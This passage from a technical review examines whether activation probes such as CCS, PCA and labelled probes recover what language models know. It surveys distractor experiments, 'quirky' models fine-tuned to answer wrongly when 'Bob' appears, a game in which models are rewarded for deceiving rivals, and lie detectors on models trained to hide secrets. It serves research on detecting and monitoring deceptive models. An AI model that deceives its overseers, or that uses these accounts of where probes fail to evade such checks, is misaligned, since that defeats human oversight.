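Farquhar and colleagues used three models. T5-11B was one of the six that Burns and colleagues had tested, and T5-FLAN-XXL is the same model further trained to follow instructions. Chinchilla-70B, by far the largest, is a next-token predictor with 70 billion parameters. The researchers took activations from layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla and from the encoder's output in the T5 models. Their datasets were IMDb (film reviews), BoolQ (yes-no questions about a passage) and DBpedia (choosing which of two topics a text is about).

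Besides CCS, they ran the top-principal-component method, which they call PCA, and k-means, which splits the same difference vectors into two clusters. They used a random probe as the floor and logistic regression with labels as the ceiling. They repeated each fit with 50 random seeds and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss. Keeping only that run would help only if the runs that followed truth had lower loss, which the theorems give no reason to expect.

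The first experiment, shown in the table, added "Banana" to half the IMDb reviews and "Shed" to the other half. Without the extra words, all the unsupervised methods classified the reviews well on Chinchilla. With them, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. PCA and k-means sorted the texts by the added word instead. The CCS runs, which differed only in the probe's starting values, split into two groups, and a substantial number of them identified the word with 100% accuracy.

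It seems odd that an irrelevant word could do this. Both texts in a pair contain the same word, so comparing them ought to cancel it. The simplified activations from the account of CCS show how it can survive. Keep the constant $c$, the answer-word part $a$ and the truth part $t_i v$, and let $b_i$ be $+1$ for "Banana" and $-1$ for "Shed". The model represents the added word along $u$, and it also represents the combination of added word and answer word along a further direction $m$:

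$$\phi(x_i^+) = c + a + t_i v + b_i u + b_i m, \qquad \phi(x_i^-) = c - a - t_i v + b_i u - b_i m$$

Subtracting the averages of the two halves removes $c$ and $a$. The difference between the two texts is then

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = 2\,t_i v + 2\,b_i m$$

The word itself, $u$, has cancelled, but the combination $m$ remains. It has the same form as truth, which here is also a combination, of the answer word and the review's sentiment. If $v$ and $m$ are at right angles and the words are independent of the reviews, the top principal component is the longer of the two. Normalising over the whole dataset cannot remove $m$ without a way to tell it apart from $v$.

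This explanation requires models to have such a direction $m$ even for two unrelated words. Sam Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, thought that was "absolutely bonkers" and ran experiments to refute it. But *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024) reports that linear probes could read off the exclusive-or of two features (whether exactly one of them holds) even where the model had no evident use for it. The effect may vary in strength between models. A reader who tried it on another model got over 90% accuracy for each feature separately but at most 75% for the combination, which is about what a probe gets by detecting only whether either feature holds.

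The experiment's other results varied more across datasets and models. Chinchilla's results on BoolQ were similar to those on IMDb. On DBpedia, the correct answer was more prominent than the added word, so PCA and k-means stayed accurate, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. The added words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other models, although some CCS runs on it still detected the word instead of the answer.

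### Alice's stated opinion

The second experiment used a character's opinion, which is more likely to appear in real prompts than a random final word like "Banana". The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone agrees with and always copies. It then gave the review, a randomly assigned statement ("Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative"), and a question about what "you" think.

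With Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to classify the review, and the CCS runs no longer split into two groups. Farquhar and colleagues found the same effect at every layer they tried. Plots of the activations showed two main clusters, one for each of Alice's opinions, and each cluster had a smaller division between favourable and unfavourable reviews. The activations therefore still represented the review's sentiment, but less prominently than Alice's opinion.

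Logistic regression with the right labels still recovered the sentiment, which is consistent with this explanation. But Farquhar and colleagues report its accuracy on the training data, where a probe with thousands of weights can do well by memorising, so the evidence is weaker than it seems. Later tests on smaller models give better evidence because they held back 30% of the texts. In those tests, the labelled probe reached 85% accuracy with Alice's opinion in the prompt.

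The instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, was again harder to distract. One mention of Alice's view was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B, but for this model Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat it, with lines such as "She says it's clearly positive". They used five mentions for their main comparison, and even then CCS followed Alice in only some of the runs. They suspect that the instruction tuning made the model more robust. A drop that takes five repetitions may not carry over to ordinary prompts, although those could also repeat something five times.

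A footnote in the paper warns against concluding that the probe reads what Alice believes. Each text in the contrast pair contains two sentiment words, one from Alice and one at the end. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the two words match in the text ending in "positive" and differ in the text ending in "negative". If she thinks it is negative, the reverse is true. A probe that detected only whether the two words match would therefore give the same answers as a probe for Alice's opinion, even if the model didn't represent any belief. Recognising a repeated word is also easy and useful for a language model.

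The prompt's introduction adds another ambiguity. If everyone copies Alice, her answer is also the prescribed answer, so the result rules out only the model's own knowledge. The same is true of the column in the earlier table where the instruction is to agree with her.

### An opinion Alice never states

The third experiment, which uses DBpedia, avoids the problem of matching words by leaving Alice's opinion on the test item unstated. The prompt begins with three worked examples in which Alice picks one of two topics for a short text. In the default version she is always right. In the modified version she is wrong only when the topic is "company", and the prompt explains that this is because she dislikes capitalism. The final example has no explanation, and the contrast pair ends with Alice saying "Choice 1" or "Choice 2".

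Half of the test texts were about companies and half about the other thirteen topics. Farquhar and colleagues chose which end of each probe counted as "true" using only texts about the other topics. A probe that tracked the correct topic would then score near 100% on both halves, while a probe that tracked Alice's opinion would score near 100% on the other topics and near 0% on companies.

On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answer on the company texts. They did well on the other topics, so they had not simply failed to learn the task. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic. The plotted activations formed four clusters, which could be divided by either the right answer or Alice's, and Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that PCA and k-means were vulnerable to Alice's opinion too. The worry is reasonable, but the accuracy figures don't show this happening.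 On T5-11B, the methods seem to have learned only whether a text was about a company, with or without Alice's prejudice. On T5-FLAN-XXL, they gave the right answers throughout.

The almost-half result is the study's best evidence that a probe can pick up a character's view, since the prompt never states that view for the item in question. But the result has another possible explanation. The texts end with a report of what Alice says. If Alice always gives the wrong answer about companies, then "Alice says 'Choice 2'" can be true when Choice 1 is the right topic, and it is also the more likely continuation. A probe that tracks the literal truth of the sentence, or its likelihood, would therefore also agree with Alice.

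Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with three smaller models in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* and could not reproduce the result. On Mistral-7B, most of their CCS probes were accurate in every condition, and none predicted Alice's opinion on the company texts. PCA classified those texts with 100% accuracy.

However, the models' outputs did follow her opinion. For texts about companies, the table shows how often the more probable answer was the correct topic.

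| Model | Alice always right | Alice wrong about companies |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 39% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 17% |
| Phi-2 | 98% | 39% |

On Mistral-7B, the output mostly went along with Alice while the unsupervised probes kept giving the correct topic. This is a clearer case of roughly what Burns and colleagues had hoped to show with their misleading prefix. Laurito and colleagues think the results most likely differ from those on Chinchilla because of size, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B and may represent Alice's prejudice more cleanly. If they are right, the problem would grow as models improve. That is only a guess, because the evidence is a comparison between very few models, trained by different companies.

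### Prompt wording and the choice of method

Farquhar and colleagues inserted a distractor in the other experiments, but in the fourth they changed only the instructions. They used three prompts to ask whether a given answer to a question from TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which people often hold misconceptions, was true or false. The first contained only the true-or-false question. The second began with instructions to read each question literally and avoid common myths. The third said that a Professor Smith had been given those same instructions.

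On Chinchilla's activations, accuracy was poor with the plain prompt and better with the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. Including the professor made little difference beyond the effect of his instructions. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the results of a method that detected knowledge should not depend on whether the prompt asks the model to read literally, and that there is no principled way to decide which prompt elicits what the model knows. The differences were less systematic on the other two models, and accuracy on T5-11B was mostly at chance.

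Laurito and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA varied too much to support a conclusion, and when they checked the questions by hand, they found many ambiguous ones. They therefore moved to CommonClaim, a dataset of common claims, and found the same pattern on Mistral-7B. PCA was right 66% of the time with the plain prompt and 79% with each of the other two. CCS scored 66%, 73% and 76%, and logistic regression scored 81% with all three. Laurito and colleagues conclude that the knowledge feature itself changes with the prompt. The constant 81% suggests a simpler account, in which a labelled probe can find the information equally well under every prompt and only its prominence changes. The prompt's wording would then affect how easily an unsupervised method finds the truth direction, but not what the model knows.

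The fifth experiment compared the answers of CCS and PCA. Two methods that are each 80% accurate, with independent errors, should agree on $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of questions. In every case Farquhar and colleagues examined, CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent errors would predict. They infer that the consistency condition contributes little, which fits the earlier finding that PCA is nearly as accurate as CCS. The agreement alone is weak evidence, since any two competent methods will tend to fail on the same difficult questions. They also base a broader claim on it, that if two methods with such different motivations behave alike, future unsupervised methods may behave like them too.

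### The reply to the short list

Burns's larger argument can still hold if CCS sometimes finds the wrong feature, as long as there are few truth-like features. Farquhar and colleagues reject that premise. Language models can represent very many features, and representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people is useful for predicting internet text. Farquhar and colleagues expect further consistency conditions to exclude distractors like "Banana" but not the beliefs of simulated people.

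Their experiments neither confirm nor refute this. In the plots for the random words and for Alice's stated opinion, the distractor and the right answer both appear among the first three principal components. This favours Burns, because a search that listed the leading directions would have included the right one, and choosing between two candidates takes one bit of information. But each experiment contains a single distractor, inserted by people who knew what it was. The disagreement is about how many such features compete in ordinary text, and nobody had counted them.

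*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* later tested something close to Burns's list. It combined the first 128 or 256 principal components into a single score, weighting each component either by whether it agreed with the others or by how well it did on an easy labelled task of comparing two numbers. One test set consisted of political statements with unrelated labels for factual correctness and left- or right-wing stance. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the other methods tested, including CCS and plain PCA, gave answers that matched its political leaning better than its correctness, unlike the combined score. The combination didn't help on comments from a news site. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the combined score still matched whether it was toxic at least about as closely as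 whether it was explicit.

The political leaning that served as a distractor was already in the statements, and the prompt explicitly asked for something else. This answers the objection that "Banana" and Alice are artificial, although it doesn't involve anyone's belief about the answer.

### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix called cluster normalisation, which removes the distractor before fitting the probe. It sorts the contrast pairs into groups and then subtracts averages within each group, instead of over the whole dataset as usual.

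The sorting has to separate "Banana" from "Shed" without separating true from false. For that, Laurito and colleagues average the two activations in each pair. In the simplified activations used above,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\phi(x_i^+) + \phi(x_i^-)\big) = c + b_i u$$

Averaging the two texts in each pair cancels the answer word, the truth part and the combination $m$, leaving only the added word. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that does not need the number of groups in advance, sorts these averages into two groups, the "Banana" pairs and the "Shed" pairs. Within the "Banana" group, $b_i$ is always $+1$, so $m$ is constant across the "positive" texts, and subtracting their average removes it. This leaves $t_i v$ for one text and $-t_i v$ for the other, which is the truth part that CCS is meant to find.

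They tested this mainly on Mistral-7B with IMDb reviews, at layer 24, with 50 fits per condition. They kept the ordinary normalisation for the test texts, so the probe had to work outside the clusters it had been fitted to. Accuracy against each review's real sentiment was as follows.

| Method | Random words, usual | Random words, clustered | Stated opinion, usual | Stated opinion, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
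| CCS | 53% | 77% | 56% | 77% |
| Top principal component | 51% | 81% | 68% | 69% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 94% | – | 85% | – |

The gains from clustering are large for the random words and, for CCS, for Alice's stated opinion. Results on five other models were broadly similar, though the gains for the stated opinion were smaller and clustering made the probes worse on Phi-2. The probes still perform considerably worse than the labelled probe. Alice's opinion was also less of a distraction to begin with than it had been for Chinchilla. On Mistral-7B, only a few CCS probes followed it, and most of the rest performed at chance.

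The method assumes that the average of each pair contains no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation and say that it seems to hold in practice, but it could easily fail. A favourable review is favourable in both texts of its pair, so if the model represents tone along some direction $s$, the average becomes $c + b_i u + t_i s$. If $s$ is prominent enough, the algorithm will form separate groups for favourable and unfavourable reviews. The truth part is then constant among the "positive" texts of each group, so the subtraction removes it.

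The benefit of cluster normalisation did not carry over to a harder task. *Three Concrete Challenges* retested it on Llama 3.1 8B with school maths problems and found no appreciable improvement over the usual normalisation for either CCS or PCA. Each prompt gave one right and one wrong worked solution, and the probe had to judge whether the first was more correct than the second. The modified prompts also mentioned that "a professor said the answer is", followed by the number from one of the two solutions, picked at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions mostly lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

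One possible reason is that Alice's opinion takes only two values, which produces two distinct clusters, whereas the professor names a different number in every problem. The model has to compare his number with the two solutions to determine which one he agrees with, and the average activation may not differ clearly between the two cases.

Cluster normalisation also does not separate a model's knowledge from its simulation of somebody else's. Laurito and colleagues say so themselves, and their CommonClaim results bear it out, since clustering left the differences between the plain prompt and the professor prompt almost unchanged. The Alice who is wrong about companies shows why it cannot work in general. Let $t_i$ be $+1$ if "Choice 1" is the right topic and $-1$ if not, and let $k_i$ be $-1$ for texts about companies and $+1$ for the rest, so that Alice's answer is $k_i t_i$. If the model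 represents the right answer along $v$ and Alice's along $r$, the two texts of a pair contain

$$t_i v + k_i t_i r \qquad \text{and} \qquad -t_i v - k_i t_i r$$

These cancel in the average, so the clustering can at best separate companies from other topics. Within each group, "Choice 1" is right about half the time, so both $t_i$ and $k_i t_i$ average to zero and the subtraction removes nothing. Alice's answers remain after the subtraction for the same reason the right answers do. "Banana" was the same for both possible answers to a question, but Alice's view favours one of them, as knowledge does.

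## Models trained to answer wrongly when a name appears

Alice's opinions affected labelled probes less than unsupervised ones, but the researchers had trained the labelled probes on the same kind of prompts as the test prompts, with the right answers supplied. That doesn't help when nobody can check the model's answers. A more useful probe would learn from cases where the model answers truthfully and still detect what the model knows when it answers falsely.

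Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models to test this. They fine-tuned language models, which means continuing their training on a small specialised dataset, to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". They call the resulting models quirky. (This Alice is always right, unlike the Alice of the film reviews.)

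### How Bob gets things wrong

Mallen and colleagues chose a fairly plausible mistake for Bob to make on each of 12 two-answer datasets, so he doesn't simply give the opposite of the right answer. They also ranked the questions by difficulty and called the easiest quarter "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard". Five of the datasets are arithmetic and share one rule for Bob's mistake.

| Question | Bob's rule | What makes a question hard |
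|---|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes if it is the region's largest city | Small population |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes if its longitude is above zero | Small population |
| Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes if its country is among the ten most populous | Small population |
| Did this author write this book? | Yes if the first name is right | Few reader ratings |
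| Is this the answer to a science question? | Yes if it appears in the accompanying passage | Other models predict the answer badly |
| Is this review positive? | Yes if it contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive ones | Other models predict the answer badly |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Depends on whether the second contains a negation word | Other models predict the answer badly |
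| Is this arithmetic result right? (five datasets) | Yes if it is the right result with its first digit raised by one | Large numbers |

Bob answers "True" to "34 + 25 = 69" and "False" to "34 + 25 = 59", because he adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, 59. Alice and Bob both answer "False" to "34 + 25 = 52". The two characters often agree, so only questions where they disagree can show which character's answers a probe matches.

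Four of the datasets contain questions about what the character thinks, such as "Does Bob think that…". Bob's mistaken answer is the correct answer to those questions as worded. A probe whose output still matches the actual geography is therefore tracking neither Bob's belief nor the answer the model was trained to give.

Mallen and colleagues started from eight base models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and trained a separate copy of each on each dataset, producing 96 quirky models. To change the originals as little as possible, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts training to a small change in the weights.

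### From Alice's questions to Bob's

The main test trains a probe only on prompts that contain Alice, with her answers as labels, and then applies it to prompts that contain Bob. Mallen and colleagues note that the probe could learn to predict either the right answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same in Alice's prompts. In Bob's prompts, a probe that learned the right answer will still predict it, while a probe that learned the model's output will predict Bob's errors.

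A stricter test is to train the probe on Alice's easy questions and evaluate it on Bob's hard ones. This is closer to the intended use, in which people can check the easy answers but not the hard ones.

Mallen and colleagues report how much of the distance between Bob's accuracy and Alice's a probe recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

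All three quantities are AUROCs measured against the correct answers. The floor and ceiling both come from last-layer probes. The floor probe is trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, as a proxy for the accuracy of the model's output there. The ceiling probe is trained on the correct labels in Alice's prompts. A probe that only predicted the model's output would recover about 0% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

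| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of means | 76% | 69% |
| Difference of means with covariance correction | 73% | 60% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| Top principal component | 66% | 54% |

The best method's 89% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.89. On the hard questions, the same method reaches 0.79, and the ceiling is 0.87. So a probe trained without any prompts containing Bob recovered most of the information missing from the model's answers as Bob. On the stricter test, the share recovered rose with the capability of the base model.

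These averages include some weak cases. The percentage for capital cities alone is not meaningful because the floor for the hard questions (0.89) is so close to the ceiling (0.93), and the same is true for book authors. Mallen and colleagues avoid this problem in their averages by averaging the AUROCs before taking the ratio. On the science questions, where the percentage is meaningful, the best method recovered only 40% on the stricter test. Contrast pairs also require activations from after the answer. The fine-tuning never trained that position, so good results there depend on how the model generalises.

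The two unsupervised methods usually scored similarly on Alice's and Bob's prompts, whether the scores were high or low, so they rarely switched to the model's output. Because these methods need no labels, Mallen and colleagues could also fit them to all the prompts, including Bob's, but this lowered CCS from 54% to 15% and the principal component from 54% to 36%. CCS is also sensitive to wording. On Mistral 7B, its share fell from 67% to −1% when the prompts came in many different styles, and rose back to 52% when each of the varied prompts ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct.

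### The drop in late layers

The probes' success depends on the layer. Early layers contain little information about the answer. Probes on the middle layers usually still give the right answer in Bob's prompts, while probes on the late layers are unpredictable and sometimes match the model's output. Roger had also found the last layer unreliable when he ran CCS on GPT-J.

All the figures above therefore depend on a rule for choosing the layer. Mallen and colleagues take the earliest layer at which the probe's AUROC minus 0.5 is at least 95% of its highest value across layers. The rule needs no labels from Bob's prompts, because it uses only data of the kind the probe trained on. However, they proposed it after seeing, in their own results and other people's, that middle layers generalised better, so 89% may be somewhat optimistic as a forecast for a new model.

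The late layers still hold nearly all the information about the right answer. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on the last layer in Bob's prompts, using the correct labels, it reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for a probe trained the same way on Alice's prompts. Late-layer probes trained on Alice's prompts fail on Bob's because Alice's questions don't determine which direction to read.

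Mallen and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, fitting probes to Bob's labels in his prompts and applying them to Alice's prompts. These probes didn't switch to the model's output either, which suggests that the model represents both characters' answers whoever is present. This counts against another hypothesis they had considered, that the truth (or some typical character's view) is the only answer the model always represents, and that the model adjusts it at the end to suit the context. But many of Bob's rules are simple properties of the text, such as whether a review contains a positive word, and a model might represent those even if it had never been trained on Bob's answers. The researchers think it implausible that an ordinary model constantly represents what a particular person, such as Jennifer Aniston, knows.

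### Flagging Bob without reading the answer

A probe that gives the right answer is the more ambitious goal. A cheaper one is an alarm for when the model's answer shouldn't be trusted. Mallen and colleagues built such an alarm by collecting the probe's scores at every layer into one vector $x$ for each question. They computed the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these vectors over Alice's easy questions, and then measured how far a new question lies from that cloud:

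$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

The detector needs no examples of Bob. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95, and nearly perfectly on most of the datasets where the two characters behave clearly differently. It could detect when a probe has switched, unnoticed, to tracking the model's output, provided that the pattern of scores across the layers is still unusual.

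The detector could have done well just by noticing the name, because every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, gave each character 16 names and tested on names the detector had not seen. On Mistral 7B, detection got worse or did no better on every dataset except modular addition. Measuring distance directly on the activations gave an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over all their detectors, the Mistral score was 0.96 for squaring numbers but only 0.49 for review sentiment.

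On Mistral, the detector separated the two kinds of prompt slightly better when Alice and Bob would give the same answer (0.83) than when they would give different ones (0.79). It seems to detect that the model is answering as Bob, and Bob is often right. A detection may be a reason to look more closely, but it isn't evidence that a particular answer is false.

### Whether Bob resembles a role or a lie

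Bob is like a role in that a name in the prompt changes how the model answers, but the behaviour has a different source. A model writing as a young-earth creationist draws on a great deal of text by and about such people, whereas Bob's rules come from brief training on one narrow task. Johnston and colleagues often saw their models first learn to answer every question correctly and only later learn to treat Bob differently, and some models never learned the difference. Behaviour added this late may leave the original knowledge easy to find, while a fully developed character might not. Mallen and colleagues have a little evidence that the training method matters. When they let training change all the weights, the average share recovered on the stricter test fell from 56% to 53%.

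*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* finds that lighter ways of inducing a persona leave models less committed to its claims than emergent misalignment does. Emergent misalignment is the broad bad behaviour that some models acquire from narrow fine-tuning.

The comparison with lying is weaker still, because Bob's errors come from faulty rules of thumb and aren't meant to deceive anyone. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or learned to repeat it by reflex with no belief behind it. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something and found limited evidence that those models hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about.

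Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own that reason explicitly about a secret, such as the user's gender, and deny it when asked. They tested two kinds of activation probe on these models. Both aim to detect lying, so this isn't a direct test of truth probes. The first had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers) of 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie, and 0.52 on the trained models. The second fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Only the second probe's drop looks like an effect of training, because in a follow-up with the gender secret, the first probe did just as badly when a prompt rather than training produced the behaviour, while the second scored 0.85. They also warn that their training method may not reflect how real lying would arise.

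The quirky models are probably a better guide to a more ordinary failure, in which a model reproduces the errors of a bad data source. Mallen and colleagues give the example of a model trained partly on insecure code, which may write insecure code whenever the prompt resembles it. They acknowledge that their test leaves out the case of a model that always uses a procedure that doesn't track truth but gives wrong answers only on questions nobody can check. A probe for such a model could not be trained on prompts where the model tracks the truth, only on prompts where the wrong procedure happens to give right answers.

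### The ally and the rival

In September 2026, *The Truth Was Never Gone* isolated the underlying ambiguity in a game simple enough to analyse exactly. The system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message) contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user introduces themselves as an ally or a rival and asks for the bit's value. The model must tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In each trial, the prompt assigns random letters to the values 0 and 1, and the model answers with a letter, to keep the probe from simply reading off the symbol the model is about to print.

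Each trial then has a true bit and a prescribed answer. The table gives both.

| | An ally asks | A rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| **True bit is 1** | truth 1, prescribed 1 | truth 1, prescribed 0 |
| **True bit is 0** | truth 0, prescribed 0 | truth 0, prescribed 1 |

In the ally column the two labels are completely aliased, so fitting a probe to either one gives the same probe. In the rival column the labels are opposites. Let $s$ be the probe's score, and draw one rival trial at random with true bit 1 and one with true bit 0. The probe's AUROC as a truth detector is

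$$A_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0)$$

where the subscripts are the true bits. For the prescribed answer, the trials that count as positive are those with true bit 0, so

$$A_{\text{prescribed}} = P(s_0 > s_1) = 1 - A_{\text{truth}}$$

with ties counted as half in both. A probe fitted on allies that scores 0.006 as a truth detector on rivals is, by definition, a prescribed-answer detector that scores 0.994. The low score doesn't show that the model has hidden or stopped representing the truth. The identity is a matter of arithmetic, and the 751 cases in which the paper verifies it only test the code.

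In the paper's main experiment, the models learned the game from rewards. They earned 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for deceiving a rival, and lost points for doing otherwise. In other cases, the models received an instruction to deceive rivals instead of training. The probes read the last position of the prompt, just before the answer. One was fitted to ally trials alone and another to ally and rival trials together, both with the true bit as the label. The table shows their AUROC on new rival trials at the final layer.

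| Model | Rivals answered falsely | Fitted on allies | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (mean of three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

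Training failed for the models in the last two rows, which learned to tell every rival the same value whatever the bit, so their answer is false about half the time. The prescribed answer is still the opposite of the truth, but here the ally-fitted probe mostly reads the truth. So the ambiguity doesn't determine whether a probe will read the truth or its opposite on rival trials. The upper rows also don't show whether their probes follow the prescribed answer or the model's actual answer, because the two coincide whenever the model plays perfectly.

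Another experiment shows that a probe can validate well and still score poorly on rival trials. The paper varied the wording of the instruction to deceive rivals, with the weights of Llama-3.1-8B unchanged, and compared a probe refitted for each wording with a single fixed probe. On rival trials, the refitted probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000 and the fixed probe from 0.875 to 1.000, which suggests that much of the variation in the refitted probes' scores came from refitting rather than from changes in what the model represents. For one wording, both probes classified new ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986.

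### Training contexts that remove the ambiguity

The remedy is to train the probe on contexts in which the truth and the prescribed answer differ, and to label them by the truth. With both columns of the table in the training data, a direction that tracks the prescribed answer gets every rival trial wrong. A direction that combines the prescribed answer with the user's role also fails, because the truth is the exclusive-or of the two, which no weighted sum of them can give. Von Klinski and colleagues had fixed their probe in much the same way.

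The perfect scores in the right-hand column need several qualifications, most of which the paper raises itself. The probes fitted on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, so the effect of better data can't be separated from the effect of more data. Fitting them also requires known cases of deception labelled with the truth, which people monitoring a model that has never been caught may not have. Finally, the prompt contains the bit, so the probe may read a retained copy of the input.

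A second task addresses the last of these worries. The prompt gives two quantities, such as the number of items in each of two queues, and a rule for working out the bit from them. On Gemma-2-9B with an instruction to deceive, the probe fitted on both kinds of trial was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. It could read a stated bit by layer 4, so a copied token would have been readable much earlier. When fitted on two of the task's four wordings, the probe scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on the other two from layer 28 onwards. This is good evidence that the probe reads something the model worked out, although the model did not deceive reliably on this task, and three attempts to train it on this version with reward all failed.

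A direction can also read the bit well without having much effect on the answer. Adding the ally-fitted direction to the instructed Gemma model's activations at layer 32 moved the share of truthful answers to rivals from 16% to 93% on trials where the bit was 1. The direction fitted on both kinds of trial, which reads the truth better, moved that share only between 37% and 52%. When the bit was 0, neither direction produced a truthful answer, except the ally-fitted one at its largest negative dose. Adding the directions may therefore have shifted the model towards one answer without affecting its knowledge.

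### How far this limits the 2023 finding

The quirky-model test trains only on compliant contexts, so the ambiguity fully applies to it, as Mallen and colleagues recognised when they described it. Their result stands because they tested the probes on Bob's prompts, where the two readings give different answers, and the middle-layer probes mostly gave the right ones. Likewise, in the game's three runs with Gemma-2-9B, the ally-fitted probe read the bit correctly up to layer 16 and failed only in later layers. In both studies, probes fitted with the right labels in contexts where the model errs recovered the truth at the last layer.

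Given the 2026 result, we can't conclude from a probe's good scores in Alice's prompts that it will read knowledge in Bob's without testing it there. The useful range of layers can also be narrow. On the rewarded Llama-3.1-8B, the probe fitted on allies scored perfectly on rivals only at layers 10 to 13 of 32.

Choosing a middle layer may not always work, either. In a repeat of the queue task on Gemma-2-9B, the ally-fitted probe scored between 0.37 and 0.55 at all seven layers sampled, while the probe fitted on both kinds of trial reached 1.000. That model gave allies the right answer only 73% of the time, so the ally trials may have been poor training data for a truth probe.

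## How earlier sentences in the prompt change a probe's reading

In the quirky models and in the game with allies and rivals, the context changes which answer the model should give. Ordinary prompts more often just contain claims, in a pasted article, a search result or a user's message, that come before any question. The probe reads activations that the model has computed from all of this text. Suppose a prompt includes a report that a mayor resigned yesterday. A reader who accepts the report should change their answer about who the mayor is, so a probe whose reading changes in response to a claim may be working properly, depending on whether the claim bears on the question and what the probe is for.

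Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, distinguish the probability a model gives to a hypothesis $H$ on its own, $P(H)$, from the probability it gives to $H$ after a premise $Q$, $P(H \mid Q)$. If a probe reads the model's own knowledge, in the sense of its answer to the bare question, its output should stay close to $P(H)$ whatever comes before $H$. The outputs of the probes they tested were closer to $P(H \mid Q)$, but they also changed a lot in response to premises that should make no difference.

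### Premises marked correct or incorrect

Schouten and colleagues built their prompts from two datasets. One of them, SNLI, contains pairs of sentences about photographs that the model never sees. A typical prompt states that the model is looking at a picture, that describing it as "Four children are playing in some water" is correct, and that saying "The children are wet" is correct. Either "correct" can be changed to "incorrect". In this pair the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), but in other pairs the premise contradicts the hypothesis.

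EntailmentBank has school science questions with supporting facts. One prompt asks whether New York's shortest period of daylight occurs in December or June. Its premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is a winter month there. The hypothesis is one of the two answers, and the premises entail "December" and contradict "June". A model may well have learned these facts in training, but it can't already have information about the photographs.

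The two texts in each contrast pair differ in their last word, which is "correct" in one and "incorrect" in the other. Schouten and colleagues read the activations at that word and averaged the two estimates as CCS does. They fitted probes by CCS, by logistic regression, from the difference of means (the mass-mean direction), and by a new variant of CCS that looks for a plane across which the two activations of each pair are mirror images. They fitted each probe once on prompts without premises and once on prompts in which every premise was marked correct. The models were Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OLMo 7B with and without instruction tuning.

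### The premise effect and four errors

Let $p_0$ be the probe's reading for a hypothesis with no premise, $p_+$ its reading after a premise marked correct, and $p_-$ its reading after the same premise marked incorrect. The premise effect is

$$PE = p_+ - p_0$$

The premise's effect should be positive when the premise entails the hypothesis and negative when the premise contradicts it. Schouten and colleagues express four errors as multiples of this effect, so that a probe that reacts strongly to everything doesn't automatically look worse than one that reacts weakly. Two of the errors need two more readings, $\tilde p$ after a premise whose letters have been replaced at random, and $p'$ after a premise from a different question.

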